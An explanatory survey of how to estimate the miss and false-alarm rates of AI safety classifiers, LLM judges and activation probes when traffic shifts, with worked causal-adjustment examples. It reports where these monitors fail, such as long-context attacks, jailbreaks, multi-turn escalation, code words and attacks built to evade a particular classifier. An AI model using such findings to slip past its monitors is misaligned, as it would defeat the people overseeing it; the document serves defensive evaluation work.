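# Estimating the error rates of safety classifiers under distribution shift with causal adjustment

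## What is an error rate under distribution shift, and what does causal adjustment mean?

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, an output, an action or an internal state of an AI system as harmful or not. Its error rates are how often those labels are wrong, and developers measure them on test items whose true labels they know. Distribution shift is a difference between those test items and the items the classifier labels in use. After a shift, the measured error rates may no longer hold, and operators often lack the labels to measure them again. Causal adjustment is a family of methods for estimating the new error rates from the old labelled data, new data that is mostly unlabelled, and an explicit assumption about which parts of the process that generates the data have changed.

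### Safety classifiers and the shortage of labels

The most familiar safety classifiers are filters. One model reads the user's prompt before the AI system answers, and another reads the answer before the user sees it, as in Anthropic's first "Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing them with a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt, because an answer about "food flavorings" can look innocent if the reader hasn't seen the prompt define the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

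An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to decide whether a text is harmful. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the model and its instruction together as a function that returns 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass". Without randomness in decoding, the same text always gets the same verdict.

A probe is a much smaller model that takes the AI system's activations as input. Activations are the numbers that the system computes internally as it processes a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because the system computes the activations anyway. A probe returns a score, so an engineer has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged, and that threshold is part of the classifier.

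Labels from real use are hard to get for several reasons, most obviously privacy. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) points out that major AI platforms offer configurations with zero data retention or restricted human review. Operators can then see what a classifier decided but have no direct way to find out whether it was right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI agents, warns that the rates at which a filter allows and blocks traffic are not estimates of its error rates. Estimating error rates requires items with known labels or an independent ruling on a sample.

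Even where people may read the traffic, labelling is expensive. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to label their short attack prompts. Harm is also rare in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, someone must read about 200,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 200 harmful ones. Guarantees for separate categories require more labels still. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a classifier whose accepted decisions are right 95% of the time, and a team that wants statistical proof that at least 90% are right. To have an 80% chance of obtaining that proof, the team needs 179 labelled decisions, or 450 per category to prove it for fifty categories at once.

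### The error rates on one table

Suppose that a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 labelled items.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes, here 20 of 200, or 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 180 of 260, or 69.2%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, 20%.

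In medical writing, sensitivity is one minus the FNR, specificity is one minus the FPR, and positive predictive value is precision. FNR and FPR are each calculated within one row of the table, among items that share a true label. Precision is calculated within a column, which includes items from both rows, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless items the data contains.

All of these figures are estimates from a sample. With only 200 harmful items, a 95% confidence interval for the FNR runs from about 7% to 15%. A larger test set from the same distribution would give a more precise estimate, but only of the error rate on items like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a separate source of error, and more labels from the old distribution would not remove it.

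### What can change between source and target

Call the labelled data on which the developer tested the classifier the source data, and the data on which someone wants its error rate the target data. Let $x$ stand for an item and $y$ for its true label, with $y=1$ for harmful. The joint distribution of items and labels factorises in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors they hold fixed.

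Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of harm given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, does not. In a realistic example, Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on prompts with whole code repositories attached, which increased the length from under 10,000 tokens (word fragments) to around 900,000. A request to break into a server is equally harmful with or without a repository attached. But the classifier may do far worse on the longer prompt, because a probe that averages its score over all tokens dilutes a short harmful passage in a long harmless one. One probe trained on short prompts missed about 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies probes that detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), notes that engineers set thresholds on a particular collection of harmless prompts,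 and that the same threshold may give a quite different FPR on real users' chat than on tidy test instructions.

Under **label shift**, the base rate $P(y)$ changes, but harmful items still look the same, and so do harmless ones. Suppose a service bans many abusive accounts, the harmful share falls from 20% to 5%, and the remaining abusers write the same kinds of prompts as before. Then FNR and FPR both stay at 10%. Of 1,000 new items, 50 are harmful, and the classifier flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless items. Precision drops from 69.2% to 32.1%, even though the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless items haven't changed.

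The **harm rule itself** can also change, so that $P(y\mid x)$ differs between source and target. For example, a policy team that used to permit requests to probe other people's software for weaknesses might now forbid them without proof of permission. If this makes 40 of the 720 harmless passed items harmful, the classifier now misses 60 of 240 harmful items, and its FNR rises from 10% to 25%. The texts and the classifier's verdicts are the same as before, so someone who watched only the unlabelled traffic would not see the change.

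Real shifts are often mixtures of the pure types, and error estimates can depend a good deal on which type an analyst assumes. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) gives an artificial medical example in which the share of people with a disease rises from 10.9% in the source to 17.6% in the target. Assuming that the test's predictive values stay the same gives a target FNR of 25.9%, but the true figure is 31.8%. Assuming instead that FNR and FPR stay the same gives a precision of 42.9%, but the true figure is 40.0%. Each assumption is common practice in some part of medicine, but in this example the underlying causes of disease changed in a way that fits neither.

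### Causal diagrams and adjustment

A causal diagram is a way of putting such assumptions on paper before doing any arithmetic. It is a graph in which each arrow means that one variable directly influences another. Here is a small one for a moderated chat service:

```
[S] ──► writer's intent ──► text ──► classifier verdict
                             │
                             ▼
                         harm label
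```

The writer composes a text to get something they want. A human annotator reads the text and assigns a harm label according to the written policy. The classifier takes the same text as input and produces a verdict.

The box marked S is a selection node. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) introduced these nodes to mark every variable whose mechanism may differ between two populations. Here S points at intent, which means that different people, or people with different aims, may be writing in the target. The missing selection nodes matter most, because leaving one out assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. No selection node points at the harm label, so we assume that annotators in the target would apply the same policy in the same way. None points at the verdict either, which is a safe assumption as long as nobody changes the model, its instruction or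 its threshold. A change in the harm rule would require an S pointing at the label.

Another analyst might draw the causal arrows differently. If "harmful" means that the writer intended harm, whatever the wording, then the label comes from the intent, and the text is an effect of it. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) draws the same distinction in medicine between prognosis, which typically predicts an effect from its causes, and diagnosis, which infers a cause from its effects. It argues that different measures of performance remain stable in the two cases when the mix of patients changes.

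Adjustment is a calculation justified by a causal diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate it with a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York's population is older. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, one can estimate the overall effect in New York by averaging the Los Angeles effects, weighted by each age group's share of New York's population.

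The same step works on the table above. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 source items are long and 800 are short, and that a fifth of each group is harmful. Suppose also that the classifier missed 8 of the 160 short harmful items (5%) and 12 of the 40 long ones (30%), which accounts for the 20 misses. In the target, half of the items are long. If harm is as common at each length as it was in the source, half of the harmful target items are also long, and the adjusted FNR is the average of 5% and 30%, or 17.5%. This estimate needs no target labels, but it does require long prompts in the target to resemble long prompts in the source in every respect that affects harm or the classifier's verdict, and adjusting for length alone may well not ensure that.

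The method is *causal* because the choice of which variables to adjust for depends on why the populations differ, which researchers cannot determine from the data alone. In a variant of the Los Angeles example, researchers record language proficiency in place of age, and proficiency differs between the cities. New York's residents may be older, in which case the results need adjusting. Or they may acquire the language sooner at every age, in which case the unadjusted result is correct and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can be identical under both explanations. A moderation team that adjusts for account age would face a similar problem if new accounts became more common, since the cause could be an influx of new writers or only a reset of the service's records.

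### The estimation problem

The problem can now have an exact form. An analyst has a sample of pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$ from the source distribution $P_s$, a sample of items $X_j$ without labels from the target distribution $P_t$, and a fixed classifier $f$ that returns 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". The analyst wants

$$\mathrm{FNR}_t = P_t\big(f(X)=0 \mid Y=1\big), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_t = P_t\big(f(X)=1 \mid Y=0\big).$$

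*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) uses the same data setup for clinical risk models, with outcomes recorded only in the source. Its main example is the mean squared error, which is an average over everybody in the target. FNR is a little more awkward because it is a ratio. It is the share of target items that are harmful and passed, divided by the share that are harmful, and both shares depend on the missing labels.

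Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) state in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that estimating the target error rate is impossible without some assumption about the shift. An assumption can make the error rate identifiable, which means that the assumption and the available data together allow only one value for it. Steingrimsson and colleagues use two conditions. The first is that the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both populations, as under covariate shift. The second is overlap, which means that every kind of item found in the target can also occur in the source. If all of the source items are in English and some of the target items are in Swahili, reweighting the source items cannot make up for the lack of labelled Swahili items.

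Unlabelled data can at least partly show whether overlap holds. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) calls the other condition untestable in this setting, because the target has no outcomes to check it against.

Drift detection, one of two tasks easily confused with estimating error rates, tests whether the inputs have changed. Białek and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that sells model monitoring, observe that input changes often barely affect performance, and that drift measures don't show whether performance has improved or worsened, or by how much. Conversely, under the altered harm rule above, FNR rises by a large amount although the inputs haven't changed, so a drift detector would find nothing.

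Retraining, the other related task, tries to produce a better classifier for the target. Much of the clinical literature has this aim. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 18 papers on building models that generalise to new populations. Some of the papers weight the development data to resemble the target, while others rely on causal diagrams. Estimating an error rate, by contrast, leaves the classifier unchanged and doesn't require it to be good, since the result of Steingrimsson and colleagues holds whether or not the model is correctly specified.

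## How much do the error rates of safety classifiers change on new data?

Researchers can measure the effect of a shift directly by labeling some target data and comparing the classifier's error rates on it with those on the original data. They have done this with public datasets, generated attacks and, occasionally, real traffic, and have often found large changes. A classifier that misses fewer than 1% of attacks in a familiar dataset may miss 20% in an unfamiliar one, and false alarms can rise almost as much.

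### Probes and filters on unfamiliar data

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets and trained probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. Fomin held back one whole dataset at a time and trained on the others, whereas the usual test holds back some prompts from every dataset.

AUROC, one summary of the result, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in the stricter one. Fomin reports falls of 0.080 to 0.165 across four models.

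At a fixed threshold, the error rates changed more. On a dataset containing only ordinary company emails, a probe trained on part of the dataset flagged 0.8% of the remaining emails, while a probe trained on none of it flagged 17.4%. On a dataset of attempts to extract a chatbot's password, FNR was 0.5% for a probe trained on part of the dataset and 20.6% for one trained on none of it. The two probes in each comparison were tested on different samples of the same dataset. Among the unseen datasets that contain only attacks, FNR ranged from 1.1% to 57.2%. Error rates also depended on the underlying AI system. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

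Fomin also ran Llama Guard, a text filter from Meta, without retraining it. It missed 2.6% of plainly harmful requests but 71.1% of jailbreaks. As with short and long prompts, its overall FNR depends on the mix. It would be about 9% if 90% of attacks were plainly harmful requests and 10% were jailbreaks, and about 37% if the two were equally common.

Among developers, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to comparing test error with error on live traffic. They trained their probes partly on harmless traffic from one Google service and tested them on coding requests from another. A simple linear probe flagged 1.05% of those requests and 11.41% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Its FNR was 13.69% on short attacks, 63.32% on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and 99.13% on attacks inside very long prompts. A probe that used the highest-scoring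 tokens instead of an average missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts. All the attacks came from experts or were generated by models, so the study did not measure the FNR on attacks from real users.

Classifiers can also raise more false alarms when harmless questions are more advanced. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its first filters, reports an FPR of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from the much harder GPQA. Larger classifiers generally had lower FPRs on these questions, and the paper suggests that the smaller ones lacked the expertise to judge them.

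### Misses, false alarms and confidence

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) put about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each of seven public benchmarks into one format and reported misses and false alarms separately. The table gives the results for five general-purpose language models that Hu instructed to act as moderators.

| Model | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | Calibration error, harmless items | Calibration error, harmful items |
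|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.264 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.139 | 0.250 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.322 | 0.085 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.063 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.730 | 0.030 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence in its verdicts and the share of those verdicts that are right. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything, so its high confidence is justified on harmful items and badly misplaced on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B has the opposite problem and misses more than half of the harmful items, yet its calibration error over all items is the lowest of the five models, at 0.127. Inferring error rates from a classifier's confidence therefore requires knowing how well calibrated it is within each class. Hu found that rescaling each model's confidence by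 a single number cut the overall calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Rescaling doesn't change any verdicts, so FNR and FPR stayed the same.

The same model's error rates also varied widely between benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B's FNR ranged from 16% to 94%, and Mistral-7B's FPR from 22% to 65%. Each rate is based on about 100 items, so sampling error is at most about 10 points either way, which is too small to explain these ranges. But Hu kept each benchmark's own definition of harm, so the differences reflect changes in both the texts and the definition. Differing definitions seem to be part of the reason that ShieldGemma, a dedicated moderation model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items.

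A small change to a judge's instruction can affect its error rates as much as a new dataset can. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B's FPR on a benchmark of moral judgements went from 3% to 73% and its FNR from 80% to 2%. An operator who edits the instruction therefore can't rely on the judge's old error rates.

### An audit of LLM judges

Researchers who study jailbreaks usually use an LLM judge to count successful attacks. Validation studies have found that these judges agree well with human raters, but mostly on ordinary harmful and harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits four judges on the answers that jailbreak experiments produce.

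The auditors took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and put them to four open-weight models of different sizes. They used five prompting methods:

- asking directly, several times over
- searching for a string of characters to append to the request
- running the same search with a judge's scores as a guide
- sending many copies of the request with random changes to the characters
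- having a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly

To save labour, the auditors collected human ratings only for answers that a fifth judge had already flagged. They rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired annotators to rate another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The scale ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the auditors counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measure willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice can still count as harmful. The auditors checked 90 of the hired annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

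The paper lists the 1,437 harmful answers in this sample as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of answers falls as the ratings rise from 1 to 5.

For the main comparison, the auditors drew equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from each pairing of model and prompting method, for a total of 2,746. Random guessing would score 50% on this sample, and many of the judges' results were close to that. Averaged over judges, accuracy differed considerably between prompting methods and between categories of harm, and was slightly lower on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones. Accuracy also varied between requests. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% (the figure in the paper's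 text) or 53% (the figure in a caption). Some of that rise was inevitable, because the auditors chose the 41 requests by the judges' accuracy on the same data.

A judge that ranks answers well can still have poor accuracy if its threshold is badly placed. The auditors checked for this by computing AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. JailJudge's AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 for the judge-guided search to 0.64 for the unguided one. These scores are too low for any threshold to make the judge reliable. The other judges often had similar results, though answers from the largest model tended to be easier to rank.

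The effect of the prompting method on a judge also seems to depend on the model being prompted. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests were among the hardest to judge, and the HarmBench project's own judge scored as low as 45% on them. The same judge scored 58% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's answers to direct requests. Each pairing of method and model had about 137 answers on average, so sampling error alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 points, and this 13-point gap is only modest evidence by itself. If the interaction is real, though, an analyst can't apply a correction measured on one model to another, and needs labels for each pairing. The audit has 20 pairings with about 69 harmful answers each on average, and an FNR near 50% estimated from 69 answers is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

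Adding more judges did not solve the problem. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong according to the human labels. These mistakes can also change which attack looks strongest. In the paper's main example, the method that sends many altered copies had the highest success rate by the judge's labels, but the lowest after the auditors multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

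"Coin flip" fairly describes the four judges' performance on the audit's sample, but that sample is hard because it leaves out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. On Hu's benchmarks, Llama Guard 3, one of the four, had an FPR of 4.8% and an FNR of 34.5%, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% on balanced data.

### What accuracy and F1 leave out

Hu and Kramár and colleagues report FNR and FPR separately, and readers can calculate one of the two from Fomin's results for each dataset that contains a single class. The judge audit's main results are accuracies. On balanced data, accuracy is one minus the average of FNR and FPR, so an accuracy of 45% means only that the two rates add up to 110%. The judge might miss 10% of harmful answers and flag every harmless one, which would make attacks look far more successful than they are. Or it might miss 90% and flag 20%,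 in which case most successful attacks would not be counted.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) also reports only accuracy. Its probes scored above 98% on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other data, in some cases to nearly zero. A score near zero could mean that a probe reversed the classes almost perfectly, or that the new data came mostly from one class and the probe assigned nearly everything to the other, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

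Composite scores can be similarly misleading. In the study by Kramár and colleagues, the probe that missed 88% of long attacks still had a weighted test error of 3.53%, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

In the safety task at PAN 2026, a series of open competitions in text analysis, entrants had to decide whether an AI system's written reasoning was safe. Entries were scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines precision with the share of a class that the classifier finds. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), an entrant's own account, reports that a fine-tuned language model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test data. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.793 to 0.500, which put it ahead of XLM-RoBERTa on the test data. The training texts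 were mostly 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in a single language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Condrey's final system, which combined several prompted language models with a search for refusal phrases, scored 0.66 and came third of seven. The winner scored 0.75.

Macro F1 depends on the base rate because precision does. For the classifier in the earlier example, whose FNR and FPR stay at 10%, macro F1 drops from 0.86 to 0.71 as the harmful share falls from 20% to 5%. A different share of unsafe texts could therefore explain part of the fall at PAN, but the published scores don't show how much.

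### Shift alarms and reweighting in practice

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether an operator could detect a shift without labels. Leong's monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a set of earlier scores and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ enough. The experiment used 800 simulated runs across four classifiers and five kinds of shift. In 694 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm only after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 items after the shift began. In the other 106 runs, the monitor raised an alarm too early or on the unshifted stream.

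As Leong points out, these figures do not measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. The earlier prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so even a classifier that was working perfectly would have set off the alarm. Two further tests show that alarms can be a poor guide to errors. When Leong drew harmless traffic from five different sources, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent. When Leong used 22 attacks built to fool a particular classifier, the monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs, since most of the attacks received the same low scores as harmless prompts. However, 22 items may be too few for the monitor to detect reliably, because it raised the alarm in only 14 of 40 runs on Llama Guard, which scored most of them as harmful.

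Leong also tried to correct prediction sets for the shift. These are sets of possible labels built to include the true one 90% of the time. The correction used importance weights, which measure how much more common each kind of item is in the target than in the source. To estimate the weights, Leong trained a model to distinguish source items from target items using the classifier's internal representation of each item, which consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated the two groups perfectly. Every source item then received the minimum permitted weight, so the reweighting had almost no effect, and nothing in the procedure signalled a failure.

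Compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that included the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% on a collection of real jailbreaks, and raised ShieldGemma's share from 69.0% to 89.5%. Leong measured this improvement on only one kind of shift. The items used to set up the prediction sets were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the mix of labels as well as the inputs.

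## Can unlabelled target data alone reveal the error rate?

Unlabelled target data alone cannot reveal a classifier's error rate. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this holds even for an analyst who knows the labelled source distribution and the unlabelled target distribution perfectly. Several methods estimate error without target labels, and some do well in tests, but each builds an assumption about the shift into its calculations, where users can easily overlook it.

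### The impossibility result

The data determine $P_s(x,y)$ and $P_t(x)$, but not $P_t(y\mid x)$, the probability that a given target item is harmful. Garg and colleagues show that, if the classifier can be any function of the input, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the data and the assumptions together allow only one $P_t(y\mid x)$.

One half of the proof is simple. If the analyst knows how likely each target item is to be harmful, she also knows how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and she can average those probabilities over the target items to get the error rate.

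For the other half, suppose two versions of $P_t(y\mid x)$ remain possible, A and B. A classifier could pass every item more likely to be harmful under A than under B, and flag every item more likely to be harmful under B. Wherever A and B differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong if A is true, so its overall error rate is higher under A. Both versions fit all the data, so no calculation can show which error rate is correct.

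An analyst who knew $P_t(y\mid x)$ could also build the most accurate classifier possible, by flagging every item that is more likely than not to be harmful. So in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

No single method works for every kind of shift. If two shifts would produce the same data but different error rates, a method will give the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

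### Two answers from the same data

The 1,000-item table from the first section shows this. The classifier flagged 260 source items, of which 180 were harmful, and passed 740, of which 20 were harmful. Suppose it now flags 500 of 1,000 unlabelled target items, and the analyst uses the classifier's verdict as the only feature. She learns only one thing from the target data, which is that the flag rate has risen from 26% to 50%.

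Under covariate shift, the probability of harm given the verdict stays the same. It is 180/260, or 69.23%, for flagged items and 20/740, or 2.70%, for passed ones. The 500 flagged target items therefore include 346.2 harmful and 153.8 harmless items, and the 500 passed items include 13.5 harmful and 486.5 harmless ones. This gives

$$\mathrm{FNR}_t = \frac{13.5}{346.2+13.5} = 3.8\%, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_t = \frac{153.8}{153.8+486.5} = 24.0\%.$$

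Under label shift, FNR and FPR both stay at 10%, and the unknown is the base rate, $\pi$. The classifier flags 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, so

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.5, \qquad \pi = \frac{0.5-0.1}{0.8} = 50\%.$$

Of the 500 harmful items, the classifier flags 450 and passes 50. Of the 500 harmless items, it flags 50 and passes 450.

| | Source | Target, covariate shift | Target, label shift |
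|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 26% | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate | 20% | 36.0% | 50% |
| FNR | 10% | 3.8% | 10% |
| FPR | 10% | 24.0% | 10% |
| Precision | 69.2% | 69.2% | 90% |
| Harmful items passed, per 1,000 | 20 | 13.5 | 50 |

The same data support both answers. An operator who believed the first might loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms, even though nearly four times as many harmful items are getting through if the second is correct. Without any assumption, the FNR could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the passed items could all be harmless or could include every harmful item in the target.

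The full text gives the analyst more to check than the verdict alone, but it may still not reveal the error rate. Label shift implies that the target traffic mixes the source's harmful and harmless traffic in new proportions, and unlabelled data can contradict this. Here, a flag rate of 95% would have ruled out label shift, because a classifier with these error rates flags at most 90% of any such mixture. Covariate shift can't be tested without target labels.

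Garg and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions fit the whole distribution of inputs. Each class follows a bell curve, and the target mixes the two curves in new proportions. The two assumptions can then imply different overall error rates for a classifier, but the rates are equal if the source is half harmful and the classifier's cut-off lies midway between the curves. Garg and colleagues state that the rates differ for every classifier, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign.

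Covariate shift and label shift can imply different FNRs even when they imply the same overall error rate. Suppose that half of the source items are harmful, the FNR and FPR are both 10%, and the flag rate rises from 50% in the source data to 70% in the target data. Both assumptions imply that 10% of the target verdicts are wrong, but the FNR is 4.5% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift. A correct estimate of accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the FNR.

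*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers a mix of the two types of shift, in which the base rate and a few features change together, and gives conditions under which the error is identifiable. The analyst still has to assume that only a few features changed.

### Estimates from the classifier's confidence

Most label-free methods use the classifier's own confidence, which takes no extra work to collect and is often lower on items that the classifier gets wrong. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which first finds a threshold such that the share of source items with confidence below it equals the source error rate. ATC then uses the share of target items below the same threshold as its estimate of the target error rate. In the table above, the classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, so the threshold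 goes just above the 100 least confident verdicts. If 160 of 1,000 target items fall below it, ATC estimates an error rate of 16%.

Some of the 100 verdicts with confidence below the threshold are correct, and some of the 100 mistakes are above it. The threshold makes these two counts equal in the source data. ATC estimates the target error rate correctly only if they are also equal in the target data.

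This often held approximately in Garg and colleagues' tests, most of which used image classifiers. With recalibrated scores, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by less than 5 points on average on most datasets. The test closest to safety classification used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. ATC's average error there was about 7 points, compared with 11 to 17 for the alternatives. ATC did worse when the target contained new kinds of object within familiar categories, with average errors of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 when the kinds were familiar. A new style of jailbreak would be a similar change, since it belongs to a familiar class but looks different from earlier examples.

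Garg and colleagues also showed, in a simple case, that ATC overestimates accuracy if the target lacks the clearest examples of each class. Attackers who learn to avoid blatant wording could cause the same problem for a safety classifier. Confidence can also stay high while accuracy collapses. Leong cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which a small drift in safety classifiers' internal representations had this effect.

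ATC estimates accuracy, but a related method, confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), also gives FNR and FPR. It requires a calibrated probability of harm for each item, $c(x)$, which means that among items with $c(x)=0.3$, 30% are harmful. The sum of these probabilities over the passed items is then the expected number of misses, and the sum over all items is the expected number of harmful items:

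$$\widehat{\mathrm{FNR}}_t = \frac{\sum_{j:\,f(X_j)=0} c(X_j)}{\sum_j c(X_j)}.$$

In the example above, the calibrated probabilities are 69.23% for a flag and 2.70% for a pass, and the formula gives 3.8%, the same answer as under covariate shift. Under label shift, the probabilities would no longer be calibrated, because 90% of flagged target items would be harmful.

Calibration can fail even under covariate shift, as the earlier example of short and long prompts shows. The classifier missed 5% of short harmful items and 30% of long ones, and the share of long prompts rose from 20% in the source to 50% in the target. Suppose that its FPR is 10% at both lengths. A passed item then has a 2.7% chance of being harmful in the source but a 4.6% chance in the target, because more of the passed items are long. CBPE with the old probabilities would estimate an FNR of 10.7%, while the correct value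 is 17.5%.

Białek and colleagues designed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE) to fix this. They estimate importance weights as Leong did, with a model that distinguishes source items from target items, and recalibrate the scores on the weighted source data. They then apply the CBPE formula to the target. In the example of short and long prompts, weighting by length raises the probability for a pass to 4.6% and gives the correct FNR.

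The tests of PAPE covered 959 combinations of model and dataset, with models that predict income, employment and similar outcomes from US census data. Each error was divided by the standard error expected from random sampling, so that errors could be compared across cases. Even if a model's accuracy were stable, random fluctuation would produce an average error of about 0.8 on this scale.

| Method | Error for accuracy | Error for F1 |
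|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.90 |

PAPE performed best on both measures, though its lead over CBPE and importance weighting was modest. ATC was barely better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed, and for F1 it was worse than assuming no change.

Białek and colleagues also prove that PAPE's error for accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error in the target. The proof covers only measures that average over individual items, so it does not extend to FNR.

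PAPE assumes covariate shift and overlap, and it works best on data with few features, so it is poorly suited to text or internal activations. Neither its weights nor a drift detector can pick up a shift that changes only the outcomes. In a simulation by Priye and colleagues, monitoring detected such a shift, at 2.5% severity, within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

### Testing for a drop in accuracy

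An operator may only need to know whether accuracy has fallen too far. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. It takes a dozen signals from the classifier's output, such as the highest class probability and the gap between the top two scores, and uses labelled source data to train a small model that predicts from these signals whether a verdict is correct. It then averages the predictions separately over the test data and the target data. If there is strong evidence that the target average is no more than a chosen margin below the test average, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise, it returns "inconclusive".

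With a margin of zero, the filter's decisions on CivilComments were right 93.3% of the time, though the comments it assessed came from the same distribution as the test data. On satellite images, which included real shifts in time and place, accuracy dropped by more than 3 points in roughly 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of them.

The significance level limits the risk of wrongly approving a classifier only if the correctness predictions are calibrated on both datasets, or if the operator knows how far off they are. Suppose that the predictions are accurate on the test data but 10 points too optimistic on the target, and that the operator will accept a drop of 3 points. The estimated target accuracy would then have to be 7 points higher than the test accuracy to justify approval. Measuring the 10-point error requires target labels, and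 Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a small labelled sample periodically. They also exclude label shift and assume that nobody is trying to fool the filter, although many users of a safety classifier try to do so.

### Estimators built for guardrails

Two systems from 2026 apply correctness prediction to safety classifiers. In CorrectGuard, by Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft, a separate model reads the text and the classifier's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right, without needing access to the classifier's internals. The researchers used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless text and, like Fomin, held out one dataset at a time. They tested three open-weight classifiers, whose average FNRs ranged from 46% to 59%.

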